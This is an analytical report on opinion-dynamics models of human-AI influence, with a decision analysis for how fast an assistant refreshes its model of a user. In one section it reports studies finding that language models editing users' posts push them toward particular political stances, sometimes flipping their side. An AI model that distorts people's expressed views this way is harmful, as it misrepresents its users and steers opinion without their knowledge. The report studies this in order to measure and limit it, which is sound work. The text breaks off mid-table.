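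Such a test was informative in an earlier design, where simulated users and an AI tutor shared a knowledge base capped at 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list, research integrity in one and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. When Qiu and colleagues removed the cap, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded the cap was the main cause and abandoned the design.

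Their appendix also contains a clue about the second row. It describes a group that started strongly on one side of the population decline issue and ended strongly on the other. A default opinion can explain this reversal, but double counting can't easily do so because it makes a group surer of what it already believes.

### A default opinion that the agents drift towards

To find out which rule language-model agents follow, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted eight versions of the classical rules to their discussions. Groups of 30 agents exchanged posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and a separate program converted each post into a number from −1, full disagreement, to +1, full agreement. Three model families played the agents: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Leaving out a refinement that gives like-minded neighbours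 more weight, which hardly improved the fit, the fullest rule is

new opinion = a × own opinion + b × neighbours' average + c × starting opinion + d × default opinion

The four weights add up to 1, and all agents in a group share the same default. Adding the default term cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. It helped in every combination of model and topic except Gemma 3 on climate change, where the simpler rules already fitted well. Anchoring agents to their starting opinions barely improved the predictions.

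For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights are 0.669, 0.004, 0.038 and 0.289, and the default opinion is 0.85. Suppose every agent starts at −1. After one step each of them moves to

−0.669 − 0.004 − 0.038 + 0.289 × 0.85 = −0.465

So a unanimous group gives up about half of its opposition although nobody in it has argued for the other side. Under the same equation, its average eventually settles at +0.63, compared with +0.87 if everyone starts at +1. The starting opinions could hardly be further apart, but the outcomes differ by less than an eighth of the scale.

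Other models give their neighbours more weight. For Gemma 3 on gun control, the neighbours' weight is 0.165, almost the same as the default's 0.172. But neighbours mostly draw agents towards each other, while the default determines where they converge, so a Gemma 3 group that starts at −1 would still end up near its default of +0.4.

Probine and colleagues also fitted versions with no social influence, and one of these best predicted the group's average or distribution for several, but not all, combinations of model and topic. The best-fitting weights in the fuller rule still include some influence from neighbours. The researchers also warn that the default term may include effects of the prompt or of how they measured opinions, so it isn't necessarily a belief that the model holds.

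*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) provides a second comparison. It tested 50 agents played by Llama 3.2 against the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, which anchors people partly to their starting opinions, using the same group size and network. Opinions ranged from −2 to +2. Most agents started at −1, 0 or +1 and could move by one category per round, while up to ten agents stayed at +2 throughout. The table shows how far the other agents moved on average in ten rounds, across 15 runs.

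| Agents fixed at +2 | Friedkin-Johnsen | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three topics, the agents moved well over half a category towards agreement without being pushed. Berjawi and colleagues attribute the shift on vaccine mandates, one of the three, to a bias in the model itself. The agents did not drift this way on AI safety, but ten fixed agents still moved the others by 1.49 categories. The agents therefore do influence each other, and a default opinion alone can't explain their behaviour.

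Berjawi and colleagues conclude that a stubborn minority has more influence when agents converse in language than the classical rule predicts. This conclusion depends on the stubbornness s of the classical agents, which they set at 0.5 without fitting it to anything. At that value, their printed formula implies that ten fixed agents should move the rest by about 0.34, which is lower than the 0.47 they report. With s at 0.1, the formula gives 1.25 after ten rounds. The shift for Llama 3.2 is between 1.13 and 1.47 after subtracting the drift that happens with no fixed agents, so most of the apparent amplification could disappear with a different choice of s.

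*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about the third row of predictions. It measures three biases in dialogues between agents: a lean towards the model's default stance on the topic, a tendency to agree with the statement in the prompt, and a pull towards the opinion of whoever speaks first. Opinions quickly converged on a shared end point, and further training a model on strongly opinionated statements moved that end point accordingly.

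*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which tested six language models in simulated public deliberations, comes closest to the control missing for the first row. The agents exchanged arguments and often changed position, but they changed in similar ways when they couldn't see each other's contributions.

None of these studies reran the lock-in simulation with GPT-4.1-nano, so they don't prove that its agents were drifting towards a default. But they make that explanation at least as plausible as the loop. Until someone runs the control, the simulation adds little support to the theorem, which depends on its own assumptions about trust and double counting.

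### The rule inside the prompt and the model

In an equation, one number, s, sets how stubborn people are. In a language-model simulation, a line of the prompt can set it. In *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares simulated discussions with real ones, removing each agent's initial opinion and first post from its memory roughly doubled the convergence of agents played by GPT-4o mini. The spread of their private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. Conversely, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, restating the agents' starting positions sharply reduced how much they moved. A modeller who decides how often to remind an agent of its views is therefore choosing a value of s, perhaps without realising it.

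Trust is just as hard to quantify. In one exchange printed by Qiu and colleagues, an agent believes that Ginsburg's pride ruined her legacy. The authority praises her resilience, the prompt gives the agent "slightly elevated trust", and the agent concludes that her resilience justified staying. The agent moves nearly all the way to the authority's position in a single step, although most readers would take "slightly elevated" to mean a weak pull. To measure the effect of such a phrase, a researcher would have to vary it and record how far the agents move.

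Small programming errors can also change the updating rule. In three of the five printed exchanges, the agent receives the authority's actual conclusion. In another, the authority settles on a "complex balance of duty and resilience", but the program's message to the agent gives the authority's view as the agent's own opinion, that Ginsburg's choice is selfish. The agent treats this as expert confirmation. If this error happened often, it would unintentionally strengthen existing opinions.

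Changing the language model can change which updating rule the agents follow. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that some groups of agents followed DeGroot averaging almost perfectly and that most fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule reasonably well. Groups played by Mistral Large fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule poorly and probably followed some other rule. Structural sensitivity therefore remains, but it now comes from the choice of language model. In the lock-in simulation, the main text lists GPT-4.1-nano as the authority but an appendix table lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it is unclear which model was used.

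Giving the agents different roles does little to make them behave differently from one another. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations, in each of which 48 agents judged whether statements such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma" were correct. When one model played all 48 agents in the same role, they all started with the same answer. When the agents had randomly assigned professions, they still all started with the same answer in 65% of runs. Agents with professions changed their answers more often, but they tended to change them back, and the share holding the most common answer rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

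Using 15 differently trained versions of Llama 3 produced real variety. On average, only about 70% of agents initially shared the most common answer, and discussion raised that share by 17 to 19 percentage points. The agents were answering about factual statements, so the numbers may not carry over to values. But they suggest that 100 characters played by one model are closer to one person answering 100 times than to a population. This is a serious weakness in a test of lock-in because the theorem assumes that people's errors are independent.

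### Comparisons with real people

This matters for a model of human-AI co-evolution only to the extent that the agents resemble people. The available evidence suggests that they agree with each other too readily. *DEBATE* compared human discussion groups with groups simulated using Llama-3.1-8B. In 20 groups whose posts human annotators had scored, disagreement in public posts fell by 0.12 among people and 0.24 among agents. In private opinions it fell by 0.11 among people and 0.33 among agents. The agents' drop was therefore twice the human drop in public but three times in private, so shrinking every simulated change by the same factor wouldn't correct the error.

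Detailed information about real people doesn't solve the problem either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built agents from the profiles of participants in South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll, where a panel of citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial range of opinions nor the way those opinions changed between surveys.

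Replacing only the simulated people with real ones can reverse the result of a simulation in which the "people" do most of the changing. In the experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed contested motions with a language model. Their opinions barely moved, but the model's moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, mostly towards neutral. In terms of Tomašev and colleagues' assistant model, that looks like a small α and a large λ, the combination with the shortest lag. One conversation can't show what happens over years, though, and a model that gives way in an argument hasn't necessarily updated a lasting record of the user.

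Most of these experiments used small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Probine and colleagues suggest that recent training may make models give more weight to the current conversation, though three model families are too few to establish this. Giving it more weight would not necessarily make a model a better stand-in for a person, since people in these comparisons gave it less weight than the models did.

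Larooij and Törnberg reviewed this field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that researchers rarely check their simulations adequately against reality, and argued that language models may make this validation harder because they are complex and opaque. Later critical reviews, summarised in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), add that agents drift towards an "average persona" and that results change with the prompt and the model version. Savcisens and colleagues say that nobody should base human-facing policy claims on their results, and a developer deciding how an assistant should treat its users is making that kind of claim.

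### Where these simulations help

The case for language-model agents is stronger when they aren't used as substitutes for people. They can express reasons, hedge and change the subject, so they can produce effects that a model with one number per person leaves out. Berjawi and colleagues found that ordinary agents adopted the wording of the stubborn minority even where their stated positions had moved only moderately, so someone who read only the text would overestimate how much the group agreed. Linear pull could not have suggested this hypothesis, which would be useful to test on human users.

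Supporters also point to comparisons in which these agents outdo the classical rules. Probine and colleagues' survey cites a study in which language-model simulations produced polarisation more readily than the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence rules. This is an advantage if real people polarise in the same way and for the same reasons, but comparing simulations with each other can't establish that they do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* proposes a less demanding use, simulating deliberation to find arguments and perspectives that a design team might have missed.

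Language-model simulations are also well suited to studying networks made up entirely of AI agents, because they run the systems being studied. The same is true of the AI half of a human-AI loop. When GPT-4.1-nano plays the authority, a real language model is summarising opinions, and a developer needs to know about any biases it introduces.

This makes two of the simpler designs by Qiu and colleagues more interesting than the one they featured. In both, equations govern the users and a language model plays only the authority, so the modeller can see and replace the rule for people, as in any other toy model. In one of these simulations, the users' beliefs that "Barack Obama is a good president" started centred on 0.5 and converged on 0.89. Counting the same evidence repeatedly could push such a group to either extreme by chance, so a single run can't show whether this loop or the language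 model's own leaning caused the shift. The loop would be the likelier cause if about half of a hundred runs ended near 0.1, and the language model would be if nearly all ended near 0.9.

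## Using a model to forecast how large an effect will be

Some social networks have let a language model rewrite their users' posts. If the model slightly changes the opinion each post expresses, the operator may want to know how far opinion across the network will eventually shift. A shift of half a percent of the opinion scale might not justify any action, but a shift of 13% probably would. The same mechanism could produce either shift, in the same direction, so the operator can't learn which to expect from a model that only illustrates the mechanism.

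### Four requirements

A quantitative forecast needs four things that an illustration can do without:

1. An updating rule that someone has measured on people similar to those in the forecast.
2. Measured parameters, with their margins of error.
3. A length of calendar time for each step of the model.
4. Success in predicting data that the modeller didn't use to build or adjust the model.

It is easy to overlook that a forecast of how long an effect will last depends on how much real time each model step represents. In the assistant model by Tomašev and colleagues, a user with a strong assistant needs 128 steps to make up most of her lag after a shock. That would be about four months if a step is a day, and about two and a half years if it is a week.

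The modeller can't pick a step length for convenience either, because all the rates in the model have to match real speeds over the same step. Suppose a study found that people close 5% of the gap between their values and their circumstances in a month. That matches the default w = 0.05 if a step is a month. But an assistant that closes a tenth of its own gap every night closes about 96% of it in a month, so λ would be 0.96 instead of the default 0.1. With α still at 0.1, the assistant would lengthen the user's lag by about a tenth, instead of doubling it as it does with the default λ.

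### A model with one measured input

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) come closer to a forecast than most in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, because they measured the AI's part of their model. They tested how nine language models from five families change the opinion expressed in a text when editing it. In one task the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post, and in the other they improved an existing post. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and the researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

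A set of five classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. Nearly every combination of model and topic showed a bias in one direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved existing posts towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted its bias (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but tended to edit posts towards "against".

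These estimates exclude edits that switched a post to the opposite side, because few users would publish them. Such edits were common on some topics. The table shows the percentage of improved posts that changed sides for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested.

| Topic | Gemma, against to in favour | Gemma, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against |
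|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. One person mocked alarm about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but a Ministral model turned the post into an earnest appeal for climate action.

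Each score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so a post can rise from 0.70 to 0.97 because its author's view has become easier to recognise, even if the view is no more extreme. Clearer writing alone would move scores on both sides towards the extremes, so it doesn't explain a shift in one direction. But its effect on the scores leaves some doubt about how far readers would think the author's opinion had moved.

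Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated how the measured edits would affect a network of people who follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with stubbornness s, and see their neighbours' posts after any editing. The network, taken from Twitter, had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million connections. In a typical run, 40% of users started in favour, 60% had Gemma edit everything they posted, and s averaged 0.3. Over 100 steps, the average opinion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias. In the most extreme setting for abortion, it moved 8.9 times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it.

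The researchers assumed the share of users who accept the edits, as well as the users' starting opinions and stubbornness. The updating rule has some support, since they cite studies that applied it to book clubs and the Paris climate agreement negotiations. But how firmly a diplomat holds a negotiating position is a poor guide to how firmly someone scrolling through a feed holds an opinion.

### How much depends on stubbornness

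A simplified case shows what the assumed value of s does to the forecast. Suppose everyone starts at the same opinion x₀, everyone is equally stubborn, and the AI edits every post. Editing keeps a share m of the original opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's neutral point ν, the opinion it would leave unchanged:

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Because everyone holds the same opinion x at any given step, so do each person's neighbours, whatever the network looks like. Each person therefore moves to

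new x = s × x₀ + (1 − s) × (m × x + (1 − m) × ν)

Once opinions have settled, the new x equals the old x. Solving for x and subtracting x₀ gives

shift = (1 − s)(1 − m)(ν − x₀) ÷ (1 − m(1 − s))

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a more general version of this formula. The figures in the next table were calculated for this report, using the illustrative values m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and x₀ = 0.5. With these values, the first edit moves a post by 0.02.

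| Stubbornness, s | Final shift in opinion | Shift relative to the first edit | Steps to reach about 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.131 | 6.6 times | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 2.9 times | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.24 times | 2 |

The forecast changes about 27-fold between the first row and the last, although the AI does the same thing in both. The network amplifies the AI's bias only if s is below m ÷ (1 + m), which is 0.47 here. If s is higher, people's attachment to their starting opinions makes the final shift smaller than the effect of a single edit.

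Errors in the measured part of the model matter less. If editing replaced 20% of the original opinion instead of 10%, the shift at s = 0.2 would rise from 0.057 to 0.089, a factor of about 1.6. If s were zero, which is DeGroot averaging, even the lightest editing would eventually move everyone to ν, a shift of 0.2. Better measurements of the language model would therefore do little to narrow this forecast until somebody measures s in people.

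Even a good measurement of the AI can go out of date quickly. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts to readers. They tested 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and found that Grok backed the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. X could quickly make the same change. LinkedIn has already discontinued the post-improvement button that inspired the editing task.

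### A test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a separate website over a year. Under the lock-in hypothesis, people's ideas should become less varied as the loop runs, and the decline should steepen when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

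To measure variety, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broader clusters above. For any two concepts, they found the smallest cluster containing both. If that cluster is usually large, people are talking about unrelated things, and the variety score is high. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, for example, a typical shared cluster of 10,000 gives a score of 0.67. Their main analysis covered only the concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which made up 2.5% of the total.

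Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Both trends were statistically significant. The evidence on new versions is more consistent, with the trend in diversity turning downwards at all three version changes in the data. For the last change to GPT-3.5, however, only two of the six measures tried show a significant downward break, and one points weakly the other way.

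They also followed individual heavy users (181 to 272, depending on the measure) to check whether the breaks came from different people joining the site. On all six measures, a user's diversity was lower after more version changes, allowing for time, language and other factors. Two of the six results were significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035), but the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Neither significant result would pass a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. That correction is too harsh for measures that overlap this much, but the overlap also makes six results in the same direction much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

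The analysis gives some support to the idea that a new model version changes what people talk about, but much less evidence about why. A new version may write differently, refuse different requests or handle different tasks well, and any of these could narrow the range of topics even if nobody had trained it on users' conversations. Specialised work may also have moved between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden topics. The GPT-4 data has a four-month gap, and the method they used to find the breaks can't always separate the effect of the new version from that of other events around the same date. They say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

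The analysis is also limited as a test of the lock-in theorem because it measures which subjects come up, while the theorem is about how confident and how wrong people are. Users could discuss fewer subjects and disagree about them more. The data doesn't include any estimate of trust between people and AI either, so it can't show which side of the theorem's threshold real users are on. And since the theorem doesn't specify how much diversity should fall, the drops can't count as a successful quantitative forecast.

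### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have better evidence about social media feeds, which also choose what to show people partly based on their past behaviour. Most of the experiments on feeds measured affective polarisation, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other, using a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Another of these experiments replaced the platforms' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification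 of divisive content on social media* reports that this also had no significant effect on affective polarisation, measured between two weeks and three months after the start.

Three newer experiments did not need the platforms' cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid users of X to switch its algorithm on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up the feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used a similar extension to compare five algorithms that favoured constructive posts, posts with cross-party appeal or reliable news.

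| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | X, 2023 | X, 2024 | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 |
| Users | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Length of treatment | About 7 weeks | 1 week | Up to 6 months |
| Effect on affective polarisation | None detected | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

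The effects are small. The main polarisation index used by Stray and colleagues fell by 0.027 standard deviations, though they point out that the 1.5-degree change on the thermometer would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. A model that forecast a fall of 0.06 standard deviations would have been less accurate than a forecast of no change. Anyone who proposes a model of AI influence as a forecasting tool should have to show that it is more accurate than a forecast of no change.

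Longer treatment didn't produce a proportionally larger effect. A week of fewer hostile posts on X moved the thermometer at least as many degrees as up to six months of changes on three platforms. The two experiments changed different things and used the thermometer differently, so they don't prove that such effects level off within days. But multiplying the one-week effect by 26 would have given a six-month forecast that was far too high.

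The measured size of an effect also depends on when people are surveyed. Piccardi and colleagues asked survey questions in the feed as well as afterwards. Reducing hostile posts made people 3.2 degrees warmer in the in-feed survey, but 2.1 degrees warmer in the later one. A modeller who based the strength of an influence on people's immediate reactions, then simulated a year, could overestimate the effect from the start.

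The experiment is too small to show whether people respond in proportion to what they see, as linear pull implies. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the other saw 23% more. If responses were proportional, the 2.1 degrees of extra warmth in the first group would imply about 0.5 degrees of extra coldness in the second. The measured figure was 2.5, but its margin of error runs from 0.2 to 4.8, which includes 0.5.

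Gauthier and colleagues found an asymmetry that the simplest models would miss. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current politics 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect in the other direction. This is probably because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off.

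In the assistant model with linear pull, by contrast, a user who switches off her assistant gradually loses all the extra lag it caused. If a step is a day and w = 0.05, more than 90% of the extra lag is gone after seven weeks. If a step is a month, only about 8% is gone by then, which an experiment could easily miss. A defender of such a model could therefore explain away the result on X by choosing a longer step after seeing it. Fixing the step length in advance would have made the model refutable.

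### Why a trial on a few users can mislead

These experiments changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of users and left everyone else's as they were. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that this breaks a standard assumption of randomised trials, that one person's result doesn't depend on the treatment others receive. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, likewise notes that a new feed algorithm changes how people interact as well as what they see. If a platform adopted a new algorithm for everyone, people would see posts from friends whose views had also shifted, and some writers would change what they posted to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to reduce polarisation further, but their experiment couldn't estimate either.

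The model of AI editing can give a rough estimate of the first of these effects. Suppose the AI edits only what one person reads, and everyone else sees the original posts. Her neighbours stay at x₀, so her shift is (1 − s)(1 − m)(ν − x₀). The table compares this with the shift when everybody reads edited posts, in a new calculation that uses the same illustrative values as before.

| Stubbornness, s | One reader treated | Everyone treated | Ratio |
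|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

A trial on scattered readers would thus understate the effect of a full launch by a factor of between 1.2 and 6.9. If m and ν are known, the trial's result gives s, which determines the factor. But the trial would have to be extremely precise, because the first two rows differ by only 0.003 in the trial, compared with 0.074 after a full launch. If people's answers typically change by 0.1 between surveys for unrelated reasons, telling those two rows apart would take about 34,000 people in each group. That is several times as many as Stray and colleagues had in total, though a large platform could manage it.

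A more obvious trial would fail completely. Product teams usually test a new button by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with the rest. In this model, though, people respond to their neighbours' edited posts and never to their own. Users with and without the button would read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so the comparison would find practically no difference, however large the sample and however far opinion eventually moved. (Real writers may also be influenced by the edits to their own posts, an effect that this comparison could detect.)

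### What a developer could measure

For a feature like this, the operator could apply the change to randomly chosen communities instead of scattered individuals. Suppose 80% of what people in a treated community read comes from other members, and outsiders' opinions don't change. Under the same equations, the community shifts by 0.048 if s is 0.05 and by 0.030 if s is 0.2. The difference between these two shifts is six times as large as in the trial on scattered readers, so it is easier to detect in each community, although the operator would need many separate communities to rule out coincidence.

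The operator could supply the missing timescale by surveying people after a day, a week, a month and six months. These surveys would show how quickly the effect builds up and whether it levels off, which a single survey at the end can't show. Given the lopsided result on X, the operator should also measure what happens when it withdraws the feature. For AI editing, it already has records that outside researchers lack, such as how often people accept a suggestion, alter it or go back to their own wording.

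A developer of a personal assistant could also randomly vary how far the assistant's suggestions lie from the user's current view. This would measure the updating rule directly, as the experiment with Facebook posts tried to do, but with advice from an assistant that people use every day. The developer would need users' informed consent, especially on political subjects.

Randomised experiments could address the doubts about the WildChat result. Qiu and colleagues call on AI companies to run them, and suggest that outside researchers could alter a chatbot's answers through a browser extension. A company could go further and give each user a new model version on a randomly chosen date, so that a drop in diversity after the switch couldn't be due to the news, the season or a change in who uses the product. To test whether training on users' data causes the drop, it could train two copies of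 the new version that differ only in whether they learned from recent conversations, and randomly assign users to each. If diversity fell equally in both groups, the return path from people to the AI would not be the cause.

Data of this kind would meet the first three requirements. To meet the fourth, the developer would have to fit the model to one release, publish a numerical forecast for the next before it goes out, and compare the result with both that forecast and a forecast of no change. A single success could be luck, and each new release may change the assistant enough to make the old measurements useless, so the developer would need to repeat this test for as long as it relied on the forecasts.

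## Choosing between alignment options when the models disagree

Even if the trials needed for a forecast began today, a developer would have to release an assistant and choose its refresh speed long before they finished. To make that choice, the developer needs to know which speed leaves users better off, not how far they will fall behind. Models can agree on the better speed even when their estimates of the size of the effect differ widely.

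In *Essential information*, Li, Bjornstad and colleagues (2017) ran 37 published models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, each with five possible interventions. Caseloads varied widely across the models, but reducing transmission at funerals and in the community were generally the two highest-ranked interventions.

### Seventeen models of one reopening decision

Early in the Covid pandemic, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 modelling teams when an American county of 100,000 people should reopen its non-essential workplaces. The teams supplied 17 models and compared four options over six months. These are the combined median results:

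| Option | Infections, compared with reopening at once | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen at once | 48,100 infections | 0 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Reopen when cases fall below 5% of the peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Stay closed | 82% fewer | 184 |

The models predicted very different numbers of infections for an immediate reopening, but all ranked it the worst option. Even the combined forecast was rough, since it predicted a median of 73 deaths in a county that stayed closed, while the actual median in 84 similar counties that stayed closed was 48.

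Shea and colleagues were surprised that the models agreed so well on the order, but perhaps this was to be expected, because in almost any epidemic model fewer contacts mean fewer infections. Their finding that there was no good compromise was more informative. They had hoped that waiting for the 5% mark would save many days of closure with little harm to health, but it didn't.

Counting days closed instead of infections reverses the ranking. The models could show the trade-off, but not how many infections a day of closure is worth.

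The teams also ran their models twice, with a discussion in between. This turned out to be necessary because in the first round they had counted from different dates, so they disagreed even about how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed throughout. The two meanings of "trust" in models of human-AI influence could cause the same confusion.

Shea and colleagues looked for a factor that would reverse the choice of intervention if a model included it. They found no obvious one, and wrote that such a factor would have been a top priority for research. In the assistant model, the updating rule is such a factor.

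### From a model to a choice

The following steps draw on this experience:

1. Name the decision and the options that are really available.
2. Use the model to rank the options, instead of stopping at the outcome of each.
3. Rank them again under every credible updating rule.
4. State the value judgement that makes one outcome better than another, then reverse it and see whether the ranking changes.
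5. Choose.
6. Name the observation that would reverse the choice.

One choice is whether to refresh the assistant's record of Ana slowly (λ = 0.01) or quickly (λ = 0.1). We assume for now that the world is changing in a direction she would want to follow, so being behind it or ahead of it counts as a loss. An option's regret is how much further it leaves her from present circumstances than the better option would under the same rule.

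| Updating rule | Slow refresh | Fast refresh | Regret of slow | Regret of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pull | 0.44 behind | 0.08 behind | 0.36 | 0 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.04 behind | 0.08 behind | 0 | 0.04 |
| Repulsion | 0.16 ahead | 0.02 behind | 0.14 | 0 |

The six lags come from the earlier test of the three rules. The regrets and all the decision calculations that follow are new, and Tomašev and colleagues are not responsible for them.

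A developer who doesn't know which rule is right can compare the worst case for each option. The slow refresh can leave Ana 0.36 further out than necessary, and the fast refresh only 0.04, so the fast refresh is safer. This method, called minimax regret, doesn't require probabilities for the rules.

Suppose instead that the developer gives bounded confidence a probability p and splits the rest equally between the other two rules. The two refresh speeds are then equally good when

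0.04 × p = 0.25 × (1 − p)

The left side is what the slow refresh gains if bounded confidence is right. The 0.25 on the right is what the slow refresh loses otherwise, averaged from 0.36 and 0.14. The solution is p = 0.86, so the fast refresh has the lower expected lag unless the developer is more than about 86% sure of bounded confidence. This threshold rises to 90% if the developer rules out repulsion and falls to 78% if the developer rules out linear pull.

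Bounded confidence favours the slow refresh only if Ana's limit lies between 0.02 and 0.2, so that she ignores the slow assistant's record and listens to the fast one's. The developer would therefore have to be 86% sure both that bounded confidence describes Ana and that her limit is in that range, which makes the case for the slow refresh weaker than it looks from the 86% figure alone.

### What it would be worth to know the rule

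If the three rules are equally likely, the expected lag (counting distance ahead as well as behind) is 0.213 for the slow refresh and 0.060 for the fast one. A developer who learned the true rule before choosing would switch to the slow refresh only under bounded confidence, and the expected lag would fall to 0.047. Perfect knowledge of the rule would therefore reduce the expected lag by 0.013, or about seven steps less delay, and any real study would reduce it by less.

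Learning which rule is correct helps a developer most when the two speeds look equally good. At the 86% mark, where this happens, it would cut the expected lag by 0.034. It doesn't help a developer who is already sure of the rule or would choose the same speed under every rule. Similarly, *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, which covers planning intensive-care beds for Covid, identifies some scenarios that managers had no reason to investigate before acting.

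In other problems the gain is much larger. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a later study of the Ebola models, also varied how well each intervention worked and what it cost. It reports that the right information could cut expected caseloads by more than half, whereas here it could cut the expected lag by about a fifth. The best intervention also depended on the budget, so a ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the disputed mechanism.

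The list of options matters as well. A developer unsure between slow and fast might be tempted by something in between:

| Refresh speed, λ | Linear pull | Bounded confidence | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 behind | 0.04 behind | 0.16 ahead |
| 0.025 | 0.20 behind | 0.20 behind | 0.04 ahead |
| 0.1 | 0.08 behind | 0.08 behind | 0.02 behind |
| 0.5 | 0.05 behind | 0.05 behind | 0.04 behind |

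The compromise of 0.025 is the worst choice under bounded confidence, because the record is recent enough to influence Ana but old enough to hold her back. The very fast refresh of 0.5 has the lowest average lag, but these equations leave out the risk that a fast refresh would treat a bad week as a lasting change. The calculation supports preferring 0.1 to 0.01, but it can't show that 0.1 is the right setting.

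### What counts as a loss

So far only Ana's own values have counted. The model's total score, where 1 is a perfect fit, also includes the tasks she delegates to the assistant:

| Updating rule | Slow refresh | Fast refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pull | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Repulsion | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The fast refresh does better on this measure under all three rules. A developer who cares about the total score can therefore choose between these two speeds without knowing how people update, but one who cares mainly about how Ana's own values develop needs to know that first.

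A bigger change comes from dropping the assumption that the world is moving in a good direction, which Tomašev and colleagues themselves list as a limitation. If the change is harmful, being behind it is a benefit and being ahead of it is worse than keeping up. The six lags stay the same, but the comparison now looks like this:

| Updating rule | Better option | Margin |
|---|---|---|
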